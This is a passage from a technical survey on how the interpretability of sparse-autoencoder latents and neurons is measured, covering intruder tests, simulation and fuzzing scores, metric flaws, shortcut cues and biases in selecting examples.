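Two problems with the set-up could have distorted the scores, in opposite directions. The first was that the highlighting could give away the intruder. Every activating window was centred on the residue where the latent was most active, so its middle residue was always highlighted, while an intruder's randomly placed highlights usually missed the middle. A program given only the positions of the highlights could find the intruder 80.4% of the time. Jedryszek and Crook fixed this by copying onto the intruder a real pattern of highlights from another of the latent's activating windows.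 The program's accuracy then fell to 20.4%, almost exactly chance. The number of highlights could still differ, and they estimate that this added about 0.03 to the judge's average accuracy.

Paulo and Belrose placed the intruder's highlights at random. Random tokens will usually be scattered, while many latents activate on several tokens in a row, so the spacing of the highlights may have helped their judges pick out the intruder. This would make a latent look more interpretable than it is. They did not test a guesser that saw only the highlights, so the size of this effect is unknown.

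The second problem made good latents look meaningless. Jedryszek and Crook had 20 control latents that should have been easy, because each was known to respond to a particular amino acid. The judge's accuracy on them was 0.17, no better than guessing, with a limit of 16 output tokens, and 0.97 with a limit of 512. The 16-token limit left no room to reason, and the software that read the answers often failed on replies that were not a bare number. Another Claude model, Opus 4.8, scored 0.86 under the 16-token limit because it tended to reply with just the number. Jedryszek and Crook built the controls only because an early pilot had given suspiciously similar scores near chance for every latent. Without controls, they could easily have concluded that the SAE had no interpretable latents.

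### A rule that reads only amino acids

Even with these problems fixed, it was unclear what the judge was recognizing. Jedryszek and Crook wrote a simple rule that compared the five windows only by which amino acids were highlighted, ignoring the rest of the sequence, the protein's name and the notes. The rule's accuracy over all questions was 0.363, slightly better than the judge's 0.343. Of the 17 latents that passed with the language model as judge, 16 also passed with this rule.

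In 150 questions, the most common highlighted amino acid was the same in the intruder as in the other windows, so amino acid identity could not help the judge find the intruder. The judge's accuracy was 0.153 on these questions, no better than guessing, and 0.346 on the other questions about the same latents.

A latent can therefore pass this test on a shallow pattern alone, though the pattern is still real. For example, one of the 17 latents fires on 98% of the tryptophans in the data and on nothing else, so "tryptophan" is a good description of it. The result also doesn't prove that language models can't recognize deeper patterns in proteins, because the prompt told the judge to start with the simplest explanation, the identity of the amino acid, and that was enough to answer most questions.

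The test is misleading when a latent's real pattern is narrower than the one the judge used. Another of the 17 fires on a histidine in a short motif, His-Arg-Asp, which is part of the active site in many kinases, a type of enzyme. It fires on only 0.3% of all histidines, and those are 114 times as likely to be in this motif as a random histidine. A judge who sees four highlighted histidines and one other residue will answer correctly without noticing the motif. The label "histidine" would then be wrong for more than 99% of histidines.

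Jedryszek and Crook tested this gap. In a separate step, a language model wrote a description of each of the 17 latents, and they checked the descriptions against databases of known protein features. Every claim about which amino acids a latent tends to fire on held up, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about context, such as being near the end of a helix, did. Passing the intruder test therefore doesn't guarantee that a description of context is correct. A latent can also fail the test while following a meaningful pattern. One latent scored 0.42 but was about six times as likely to fire at zinc-binding sites as the amino acids it fires on would alone predict.

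### Choosing which latents to test

Jedryszek and Crook also wanted to avoid having a language model judge thousands of latents, most of which would fail. They first tried cross-seed stability, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely a latent's direction matches one in SAEs trained from other random seeds. They compared this with residue precision, which needs only one SAE and measures the share of a latent's firing that falls on its most common amino acid.

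| Latents sent to the judge | Number judged | Number that passed | Judged per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 141 | 17 | 8.3 |
| Stability of at least 0.5 | 17 | 9 | 1.9 |
| Residue precision of at least 0.5 | 25 | 14 | 1.8 |

Both filters reduced the testing needed by more than three quarters, but residue precision missed fewer of the latents that passed. These figures are probably optimistic, because Jedryszek and Crook chose latents that fire fairly rarely after an earlier comparison had found no benefit from stability. They also thought of residue precision after seeing the results for these same 141 latents.

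The SAEs agreed best on latents that respond to an amino acid in general, which are also the ones a judge can recognize from the amino acid's identity alone, so stability and passing are not independent signs of a good latent. The stability filter kept six of the seven such latents that passed, but only three of the ten that fire on an amino acid in particular contexts. It discarded the kinase histidine latent and all the zinc latents.

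Latents can also fail to recur across training runs for reasons that have little to do with their meaning. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked latents by how much worse the language model's predictions become when each latent is set to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. A few extremely large activations make one direction account for almost all the variance, and each SAE reconstructs that direction from a different set of latents. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training, 73–99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models. Stability is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing which latents to test first, but not for choosing which to discard.

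### Matched intruders

Jedryszek and Crook recommend intruders that match the activating examples on amino-acid identity, so that a judge has to use the context. The same approach would work for text. Suppose a latent fires on "bank" in passages about finance. With an ordinary intruder, the judge sees "bank" highlighted four times and an unrelated word once, and can find the intruder without reading the rest of the passages. A matched intruder would highlight "bank" in a passage about a river, where the latent does not fire, so the judge would have to recognize something about the context to find it.

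The shallow pattern can also be a shared topic rather than the highlighted word. For a latent that fires on the word "not" in every kind of text, the four activating passages might happen to be about cooking, and a judge could reject an intruder about football without looking at the highlights. In that case, the intruder should match the topic instead of the word. EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation for the software library that contains Paulo and Belrose's tests, describes a tool that uses embeddings to find "hard negatives", non-activating examples similar in meaning to the activating ones. The library uses them to help a language model write narrower explanations, but they could also serve as intruders.

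Scores with matched intruders will usually be lower than scores with ordinary ones, and the two are not comparable, so it is more informative to report both. If the "bank" latent scores 90% with ordinary intruders and 25% with matched ones, the judge can recognize the word but not the context in which the latent fires. Some latents will have no matched intruders. The tryptophan latent, for example, fires on nearly every tryptophan, so there are hardly any silent ones to use. This is not a failure, because it means the simple description is almost completely accurate about when the latent fires.

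## Scoring a written explanation by what it predicts

Intruder detection can show that a latent follows a pattern, but not what the pattern is. Searching a dictionary for latents about medical advice, for example, requires a written explanation of each latent. Language models now write most of these explanations, and researchers test how well each explanation predicts its latent's activations.

### Simulation

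Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed the standard procedure at OpenAI. It has three steps:

1. A language model, the explainer, reads passages that activate a neuron, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. Another language model, the simulator, reads the explanation and a set of passages without their activations. It predicts the activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
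3. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The correlation is pooled, which means that it treats the tokens of all passages as one long list:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here *a*<sub>st</sub> is the real activation on token *t* of passage *s*, *â*<sub>st</sub> is the predicted activation, and bars denote averages over all tokens. Perfect predictions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Doubling every prediction leaves *r* unchanged, so the simulator's predictions don't have to be on the same scale as the real activations.

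EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". In the passage "Please stop here. Don't stop now.", which has eight tokens if each word and full stop counts as one, the feature activates only on the second "stop". If the explanation is "the word 'stop'", the simulator predicts activity on both, and *r* is about 0.65. But if every passage came from the feature's strongest examples, nearly every "stop" would follow "don't" or "won't", and the same vague explanation would score close to 1. Bills and colleagues used a mixture of top-activating and random passages, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

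"Language models can explain neurons in language models" used GPT-4 both to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and to predict the neuron's activations from that explanation. OpenAI's announcement of the same title reported that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8. That is about one neuron in 300, and the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than those written by people. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation using the neuron's activations on them.

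### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive because it needs a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argued that most of this effort is unnecessary for SAE latents. A latent is at zero on almost every token, so the most important thing to predict is whether it activates at all. They introduced two cheaper tests:

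- In detection, the judge reads the explanation and five whole passages, and says which of them activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage carry marks, and the judge says whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In activating passages the marks are on tokens where the latent is active. In the others they are on tokens where it isn't.

The instructions to the judge include an example about the tight end, a position in American football. A passage with "tight end" marked is correct, but a passage about coaches with "about" and "men" marked is incorrect, even though it is also about football.

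Researchers often summarize the answers by balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating passages accepted}}{\text{activating passages}} + \frac{\text{non-activating passages rejected}}{\text{non-activating passages}}\right)$$

A judge who accepts 80 of 100 activating passages and rejects 90 of 100 others has a balanced accuracy of 0.85, the average of 0.8 and 0.9. Balancing matters when the groups differ in size. With 20 activating passages and five others, a judge who always says yes is right 80% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues reported AUC instead, which equals balanced accuracy if the judge gives only yes-or-no answers.

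Paulo and colleagues tested more than 500 latents from Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B wrote each explanation from 40 passages, then judged 100 passages that activated the latent (ten from each activation decile) and 100 that did not. The median score was 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, compared with 0.51 for randomly assigned explanations. They estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with this judge would cost about $680 by fuzzing, $590 by detection and $3,600 by the cheapest form of simulation.

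People also rated how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 passages. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing also cost far less than simulation.

Individual latents can still get very different scores from different tests. One explanation, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge could see that a marked "is" fitted the explanation, but so many passages contain such verbs that the explanation didn't help it pick out the ones that activated the latent. An explanation about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing judge only had to tell links from other text, while the simulator had to predict which parts of a link would activate the latent.

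### What a low score can mean

A latent that has a pattern may still score low because its explanation is bad, which is why Paulo and Belrose left explanations out of their test. It may also score low because the judge applied a good explanation badly.

Paulo and colleagues give examples of how the explainer affects the score. One latent responds to descriptions of food. When the explainer was given only the latent's strongest examples, its explanation scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. When it was given examples from the whole range of activations, it wrote an explanation about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. For a latent that responds to "buffer" and related words, the strongest examples led to the worse explanation, which scored 0.80 and 0.74, compared with 0.95 and 0.93 for examples from the whole range. The latents didn't change,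 so these differences don't measure how interpretable the latents are.

A latent may also be easier to describe by its effects than by the inputs that activate it. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation but activates on a set of inputs with no simple description.

High scores are ambiguous too, since Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries could compete with trained SAEs on automated interpretability.

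Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, tried to separate these causes by replacing the single score with several. Three of them concern what activates the feature:

- Clarity: a language model writes texts that fit the description, and a program checks whether they activate the feature more strongly than random natural texts do.
- Responsiveness: a language model rates natural texts, chosen at various activation levels, as expressing the concept clearly, partly or not at all. After dropping the "partly" group, the program checks whether the feature is more active on texts that express the concept.
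- Purity: using the same ratings, the program checks whether other texts also activate the feature strongly.

A fourth score, faithfulness, measures the feature's effect on what the model writes.

Clarity and responsiveness use the formula

$$G = \left|\,2\Pr(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

where *a*<sub>c</sub> is the activation on a text with the concept and *a*<sub>n</sub> the activation on one without it. If the text with the concept has the higher activation in 90% of pairs, *G* is 0.8. Purity is average precision. To compute it, the program sorts the texts from strongest to weakest activation. At each text with the concept, it notes what share of the texts so far have the concept, and then averages these shares. If three texts have the concept and they come first, second and fourth, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, and purity is 0.92.

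One example feature from Puri and colleagues responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "ten wins under her belt", but its description is just "belt". A language model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural texts that activate the feature contain the word. A feature that responds to several unrelated things has low purity even if its description captures the main one. The pattern of scores therefore suggests whether the problem is in the description or the feature.

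The next table shows average scores for features in Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia is a public website that collects features and their explanations.

| Features | Descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with 16,000 latents | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SAE with 16,000 latents | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE with 65,000 latents | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
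| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Better descriptions raised every score for the same SAE, so some of the apparent problem with the latents came from their descriptions. Latents had higher purity than neurons but lower clarity. Puri and colleagues suggest that this is because latents stand for narrower things, which are harder to describe precisely enough to write new examples. The larger SAE had lower scores, probably for the same reason.

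Simulation scores can miss these problems. In a sample of neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% with the best simulation scores had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the rest, and their purity was lower.

FADE still relies on a language model to rate texts, and its results depend on which model is used. Of the texts that GPT-4o rated as clearly expressing a concept, Llama 3.2 1B gave only 21% the same rating, while Llama 3.3 70B agreed on 93%. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. A low score from a small model could easily be due to that model's poor ratings.

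### Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

Even with a perfect judge, a score can be misleading if the formula doesn't count certain mistakes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that activates on pets. In a set of six test images, the neuron activates on two dogs and a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the explanation, and precision is the share of fitting images that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

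| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A common way to check an explanation is to show people a neuron's top images and ask if the explanation fits. This measures only recall, which is how much of what activates the neuron is covered by the explanation. If a neuron responds to pets, the explanation "animal" has the same recall as "pet", because both cover every pet. Precision, which is how much of what the explanation covers activates the neuron, is lower for "animal". But it is the same for "dog" as for "pet", because the neuron responds to dogs too.

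Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of 18 metrics. They started with neurons whose correct concept was known and with labels showing which inputs contained it. The missing labels test removes a random half of the positive labels, as if the explanation were too narrow. The extra labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, as if it were too broad. A metric passes a test if its score drops by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons. The table shows how often the scores of some metrics dropped on real neurons.

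| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, random sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation on a random sample, F1, IoU, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). The standard scores for simulation, detection and fuzzing all failed because they barely change when an explanation is too broad.

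Balanced accuracy barely penalizes an explanation that is too broad, because most features are rare. Suppose a feature activates on one passage in 1,000, and its explanation fits all of those passages plus an equal number of others. The explanation is wrong on only about one in 1,000 of the passages where the feature is inactive, so balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995. If the explanation fit ten times as many passages as it should, balanced accuracy would still be above 0.995, although the feature would activate on only a tenth of them. Correlation over all passages falls further, from 1 to 0.71 when the explanation fits twice as many passages as it should. But if a researcher computes correlation on the 25 passages that activate the feature most and 25 random ones, the random ones will usually include none that the explanation wrongly fits, and the score won't change.

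Real mistakes are not random like the missing and extra labels in this test, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated it with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. They also used neurons whose meaning was known to check which metrics scored the correct explanation above incorrect ones. Correlation on a random sample did best, at 0.88 out of 1, while correlation on the top-and-random sample scored 0.66.

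This account is consistent with an earlier study, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether neurons activate on all the texts that fit an explanation and on no others. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that explanations with very high simulation scores had relatively low F1 scores in that study.

Better metrics require rating more passages, because a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten that activate the feature in the example. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used correlation in a study with human raters and had to deal with the extra rating this required.

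Switching from accuracy to F1 isn't enough if the sample stays the same. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reported F1 because accuracy can mislead when features are rarely active, but computed it on 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages. Because half of these passages activate the feature by design, F1 also hides most false alarms.

### Searching for counterexamples

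For one of Quirke and colleagues' features, an explanation about the verb "search" and its variants got a perfect score. But one of the passages that activate the feature, a list of book titles, also contains a "Search" that doesn't activate it. The score didn't reflect this because the random passages used for comparison rarely contain the word, so the judge could tell the two groups apart without knowing which uses of "search" activate the feature.

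A better test would look for passages that fit the explanation but don't activate the feature. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) chose non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. These sentences exposed errors that ordinary tests had missed, and they concluded that automatic explanations tend to be too broad. They also developed a method that repeatedly revises explanations and allows several parts in an explanation when a feature responds to more than one thing.

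Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, applied the same idea to latents that supposedly detect reasoning. Researchers often find such latents by comparing activations on reasoning text and other text. But certain words are more common in reasoning text, so a latent that responds to those words would look like a reasoning latent. Ma and colleagues inserted such words into other text to see if the words alone would activate the latents. They also had a language model write counterexamples, both text without reasoning that activated a latent and reasoning text that didn't. None of the latents turned out to be a genuine reasoning feature.

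### Whether similar texts activate the feature

A feature can also fail to activate on texts that seem to fit its pattern perfectly. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, call the share of such texts that do activate it the feature's sensitivity. They measure it in three steps:

1. Collect 15 activating examples, ten of them among the strongest.
2. Ask a language model to write ten new texts like them.
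3. Count how many of the new texts activate the feature.

FADE's clarity score is similar, but the language model gets a description instead of examples. Tian and colleagues left out the description so that a bad one could not lower their score. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

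They sampled 10,000 latents from a million-latent SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B and kept 2,061. The rest activated too rarely or often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. Most of the remaining latents had high sensitivity, and sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with automated interpretability scores. Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

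With only ten texts per latent, some of the 82 low scores may be due to chance. If all 1,347 latents had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would score 0.5 or less. But chance can't explain the 23 lowest scores, because a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would almost never score 0.2 or less.

Badly written texts don't seem to explain the failures either. Human judges, who didn't know where the texts came from, compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a latent with real activating texts. They rated 79% as indistinguishable from the real ones, and gave real activating texts the same rating 83% of the time.

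Low sensitivity still has two possible causes. The latent may have arbitrary gaps; for example, a latent for mathematics may fail to activate on algebra because a more specific latent activates there instead. Or the latent may follow a narrower pattern that neither the language model nor the judges noticed, like the protein latent that activated on histidine only in one motif. In either case, a reader who has seen the examples would expect the latent to activate more often than it does.

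Average sensitivity was lower for larger SAEs. This is a cost of larger dictionaries that ordinary interpretability scores don't capture.

### Scoring well without the explanation

All these tests rely on the judge needing the explanation to do well. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the test passages often reveal the answer, as the highlighting did in the protein version of intruder detection.

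Neuronpedia stores the results of past fuzzing tests. For latents in GPT-2 small, a typical test has 20 activating passages and five non-activating ones. The software cuts a 17-token window around the latent's strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of activating passages. That token is almost always marked. In non-activating passages, the software chooses the marked positions with a random number generator that it resets every time, and they almost never include the ninth token. A simple rule can therefore classify passages by whether the ninth token is marked.

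A rule that accepts a passage whenever its centre token is marked can score well without using the explanation. Suppose the centre token is marked in nine of ten activating passages and in none of ten others. The rule's balanced accuracy is then ½(0.9 + 1) = 0.95. A language model that reads the explanation and the passages, accepts eight of the activating passages and rejects nine of the others scores only ½(0.8 + 0.9) = 0.85. The rule's score would stay the same if the explanation were replaced with one for a completely different latent.

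Chen applied the rule to 1,001 stored tests of 500 randomly chosen latents. The rule scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the same passages.

Chen found three kinds of cue in public data:

- Position: in the Neuronpedia passages, the strongest activation is usually in the middle. Predicting activity on the middle token and nowhere else gives an average simulation score of 0.732.
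- Marks: non-activating passages on Neuronpedia carry more marks than activating ones, an average of 3.6 against 1.9. A rule that only counts marks scores 0.969. EleutherAI's current software no longer centres passages by default, but it always marks the same position in non-activating passages, and a rule that checks this position scores 0.978.
- Sequence: OpenAI's data for simulation lists each neuron's five strongest passages first. On 400 neurons, predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else scores 0.227, while GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160.

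GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the passages, so it cannot have used the last cue. Chen also thought of that rule only after looking at the data. But the rule shows that a simulator can get a fairly good score just by telling active passages from inactive ones. A predictor given each passage's true average activation, but nothing about individual tokens, scores 0.288.

The cues differ between collections. Newer tests of latents in Gemma 2 2B use longer passages where the peak can fall anywhere, so the centre rule scores only 0.552. The counting rule still scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, though this is based on only 27 tests of 12 latents. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, centres its passages but shows them without marks, so the mark rules cannot be applied.

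Chen also gives an upper limit on the score of any rule that reads only the marks:

$$\mathrm{BA} \le \frac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big)$$

*P*₊ and *P*₋ are the probabilities of each pattern of marks in activating and non-activating passages. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities of any group of patterns under *P*₊ and *P*₋. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

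In the ten-against-ten example, the centre token is marked in nine of the ten activating passages and in none of the non-activating ones. A rule that checks only the centre token can therefore score at most ½(1 + 0.9 − 0) = 0.95, which is the score it got. If the centre token were also marked in nine of the ten non-activating passages, the rule would accept nine activating passages but reject only one non-activating passage, and its score would be ½(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.5.

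One way to fix the tests is to give each non-activating passage the mark positions from a random activating passage of the same length for the same latent. A rule that uses only the marks would then do no better than chance on average. Chen derived this fix but did not test it. Jedryszek and Crook had already removed the shortcut from their protein windows in much the same way.

### Whether judges use the shortcut

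The figure of 0.979 depends on a reconstruction of which tokens were marked. Neuronpedia doesn't store this, so Chen worked it out from the software's current code and had to infer which version had produced the tests. If the marks in non-activating passages were instead placed completely at random, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 tests, which is not a significant difference. The problem would remain even then, because the counting rule doesn't depend on the positions of the marks.

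The language models also showed little sign of using the centre mark, although the sample was small. Chen looked for passages in which the mark pointed to the wrong answer and found 16 for each of three models. Each model accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating passages without a centre mark and correctly rejected all five non-activating passages that had one. The evidence on counting is less clear. The models tended to do better on latents where the counting rule also did better, but this may only mean that some latents have clearer patterns.

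A judge that relied only on marks would score well with any explanation, but the score of the judge Paulo and colleagues used fell to 0.51 when they gave it random explanations. It must have been using the explanation, though marks could still have influenced its answers in doubtful cases.

The risk is greater for judges trained on such passages. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's data to predict where latents activate, and it scored 0.526 on new latents. The same network trained without explanations scored 0.438, 83% as high. When Chen tested the original network on passages without the position cue, its score fell to 0.193.

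### Real and shuffled explanations

Chen removed the position cue by cutting 64-token windows from ordinary web text so that the strongest activation could be anywhere in the window. Each of 49 latents had about five activating windows and five random ones. Two models then predicted the activations from either the latent's real explanation or a shuffled one taken from another latent. The main model was Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

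| Predictor | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev, real explanation | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real explanation | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled explanation | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all latents | 0.015 |
| True average activation of each window | 0.166 |

Both models clearly used the explanations. About 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from predicting which tokens within a window were active, and only 0.045 came from distinguishing active windows from inactive ones.

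TypeSafe AI sells Jev, so a favourable result could suggest a conflict of interest. Chen declares no affiliation with or funding from the company, and used the model through its public interface. Chen also presents Jev only as proof that a judge can pass this test, not as a recommendation. The company hasn't disclosed how it trained Jev, but the results for Llama, whose weights are public, support the same conclusion.

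On Neuronpedia's passages, Jev had scored 0.478 for the same latents. Part of the drop to 0.331 may come from the longer windows and the larger share of random text rather than the position cue. The ranking of latents changed less, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two sets. In a test planned in advance, Chen did not find that the cue changed the ranking, but could have missed a moderate effect with only 49 latents and one judge. So scores from passages with cues may still be useful for comparing latents within one collection, but comparing score levels across collections is much riskier.

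Chen recommends pairing every interpretability score with the best score a rule can get without the explanation. Comparing against a shuffled explanation is also useful because it tests whether the judge uses the explanation at all, but it is an easy test to pass. For a latent that activates only on "shall" in contracts, the overly broad explanation "legal language" would easily beat a shuffled explanation about cooking. Paulo and colleagues suggest using latents with similar directions to find harder counterexamples. They cite earlier work showing that many current explanations cannot distinguish a latent from its close neighbours.

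## How the choice of features and examples creates false patterns

In the tests described so far, researchers choose which texts to run through the network, which activating examples to show, and which features to report before a judge sees anything. Any of these choices can produce a convincing pattern that a researcher who chose differently would not find. An early demonstration involved BERT, a Google language model popular with interpretability researchers around 2020.

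### One neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model. BERT's last layer gave each sentence a vector of 768 numbers, and they treated each position in this vector as a neuron. They then sorted the sentences of each collection by a neuron's activation and read the ones at the top. For neuron 221, three of the collections suggested three different meanings:

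| Collection | Sentences that activate neuron 221 most | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others mean | Song titles |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | Reports that begin with a date, such as 15 September 1940 | Historical events |
| Online novels | Characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie | Taking out an object |

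Someone who had looked only at the Quora questions would have had good reason to call this a neuron for song titles.

To find out how common the problem was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained a neuron's top ten sentences, the top ten for a random direction (a list of 768 random numbers used in place of a neuron), or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not which of the three kinds it was.

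| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

Annotators found few patterns in random sentences, which shows that they did not imagine most of the patterns they reported. But random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a pattern in the top ten is no evidence that a neuron is a natural unit of the network. The samples are small, and the two-point difference between neurons and random directions has a margin of error of about 20 points.

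A random direction in a trained network is a control for the claim that one direction is a better choice than any other. It still has some meaning, because it picks up a mixture of whatever the network represents. Later methods have done better than this control. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that SAE latents had higher simulation scores than random directions in the same layers, while the network's own axes did no better than random ones.

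### Where the patterns came from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that each collection covers only a narrow part of English and occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. A simple classifier could accurately identify which collection a sentence came from using the sentence's vector. The top sentences from two collections therefore lie in different regions, even if they activate a neuron equally strongly.

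The second cause, which explains why there is a pattern at all, is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours and resemble each other. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a direction's top ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped significantly more for directions with a pattern (0.026) than for those without one (0.010). But both values are tiny on a scale that runs to 1, so this is weak evidence that closeness is the main cause.

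Annotator error is a third source of false patterns. One annotator reported an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6. In 15 of the 29 sets of random sentences, at least one of the two annotators saw a pattern.

Some directions kept the same meaning across collections. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. In a single collection, this happened for 23–30% of the pairs of neurons and words, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, which is far more than chance would give but a small fraction of the rate in any single collection.

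### Looking only at the strongest activations

Even within a single collection of text, a feature's strongest examples can give the wrong idea of what it does. Suppose a feature responds to animals, and most strongly to dogs. The explanation "dogs" might fit 90 of its 100 strongest examples, but only 30 of 100 examples drawn from its whole range of activations. If the judge correctly rejects every non-activating passage, balanced accuracy is ½(0.90 + 1) = 0.95 with the strongest examples and ½(0.30 + 1) = 0.65 with examples from the whole range.

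A language model that reads only the strongest examples will probably write "dogs", and a test that uses only those examples will then wrongly confirm this explanation. The missed cats and horses would appear only among the weaker activations. Paulo and Belrose tested each activation decile separately and found that the pattern is often harder to recognize in the weaker ones.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much the choice of examples affects simulation scores. The explainer, GPT-4, read five of the 20 text fragments that most strongly activated a feature. The researchers then scored the simulator, GPT-3.5, on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. Scores fell significantly when the scoring used only random fragments.

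Part of that fall may be due to explanations that describe only the strongest activations. But the random-only score is also biased. Each score used only 640 tokens, and a random sample that small rarely includes a strong activation, so the correlation depends mostly on weak ones. Cunningham and colleagues expected the random-only score to underestimate how well the explanations work, and used the mixed sample for their main results.

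Neither score is a good estimate of how well an explanation works on all text, but SAE latents outscored all the alternatives with both kinds of sample, especially in early layers. The alternatives included the network's own axes, random directions and directions found by two older statistical methods. The choice of fragments therefore probably doesn't explain the SAEs' lead, although this lead had almost disappeared by the last layer, even with the mixed sample.

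Some recent papers sample more widely. Delisle and Tan gave the explainer up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range, and also drew the test examples from all four quarters. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE latents to explain predictions about clinical trials, reports a standard test on the strongest passages and a harder one that adds weakly activating passages. Wider sampling adds little computing time. The main drawback is that scores fall, so they are no longer comparable with those from papers that used only the strongest examples.

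### Picking the best of thousands

A paper may describe five features out of 10,000. If the researchers chose those five because they looked clear, readers learn what the best features look like but little about the rest. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this in one table by listing the first five features in their dictionary. The five scores ranged from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for the number 5 and some names.

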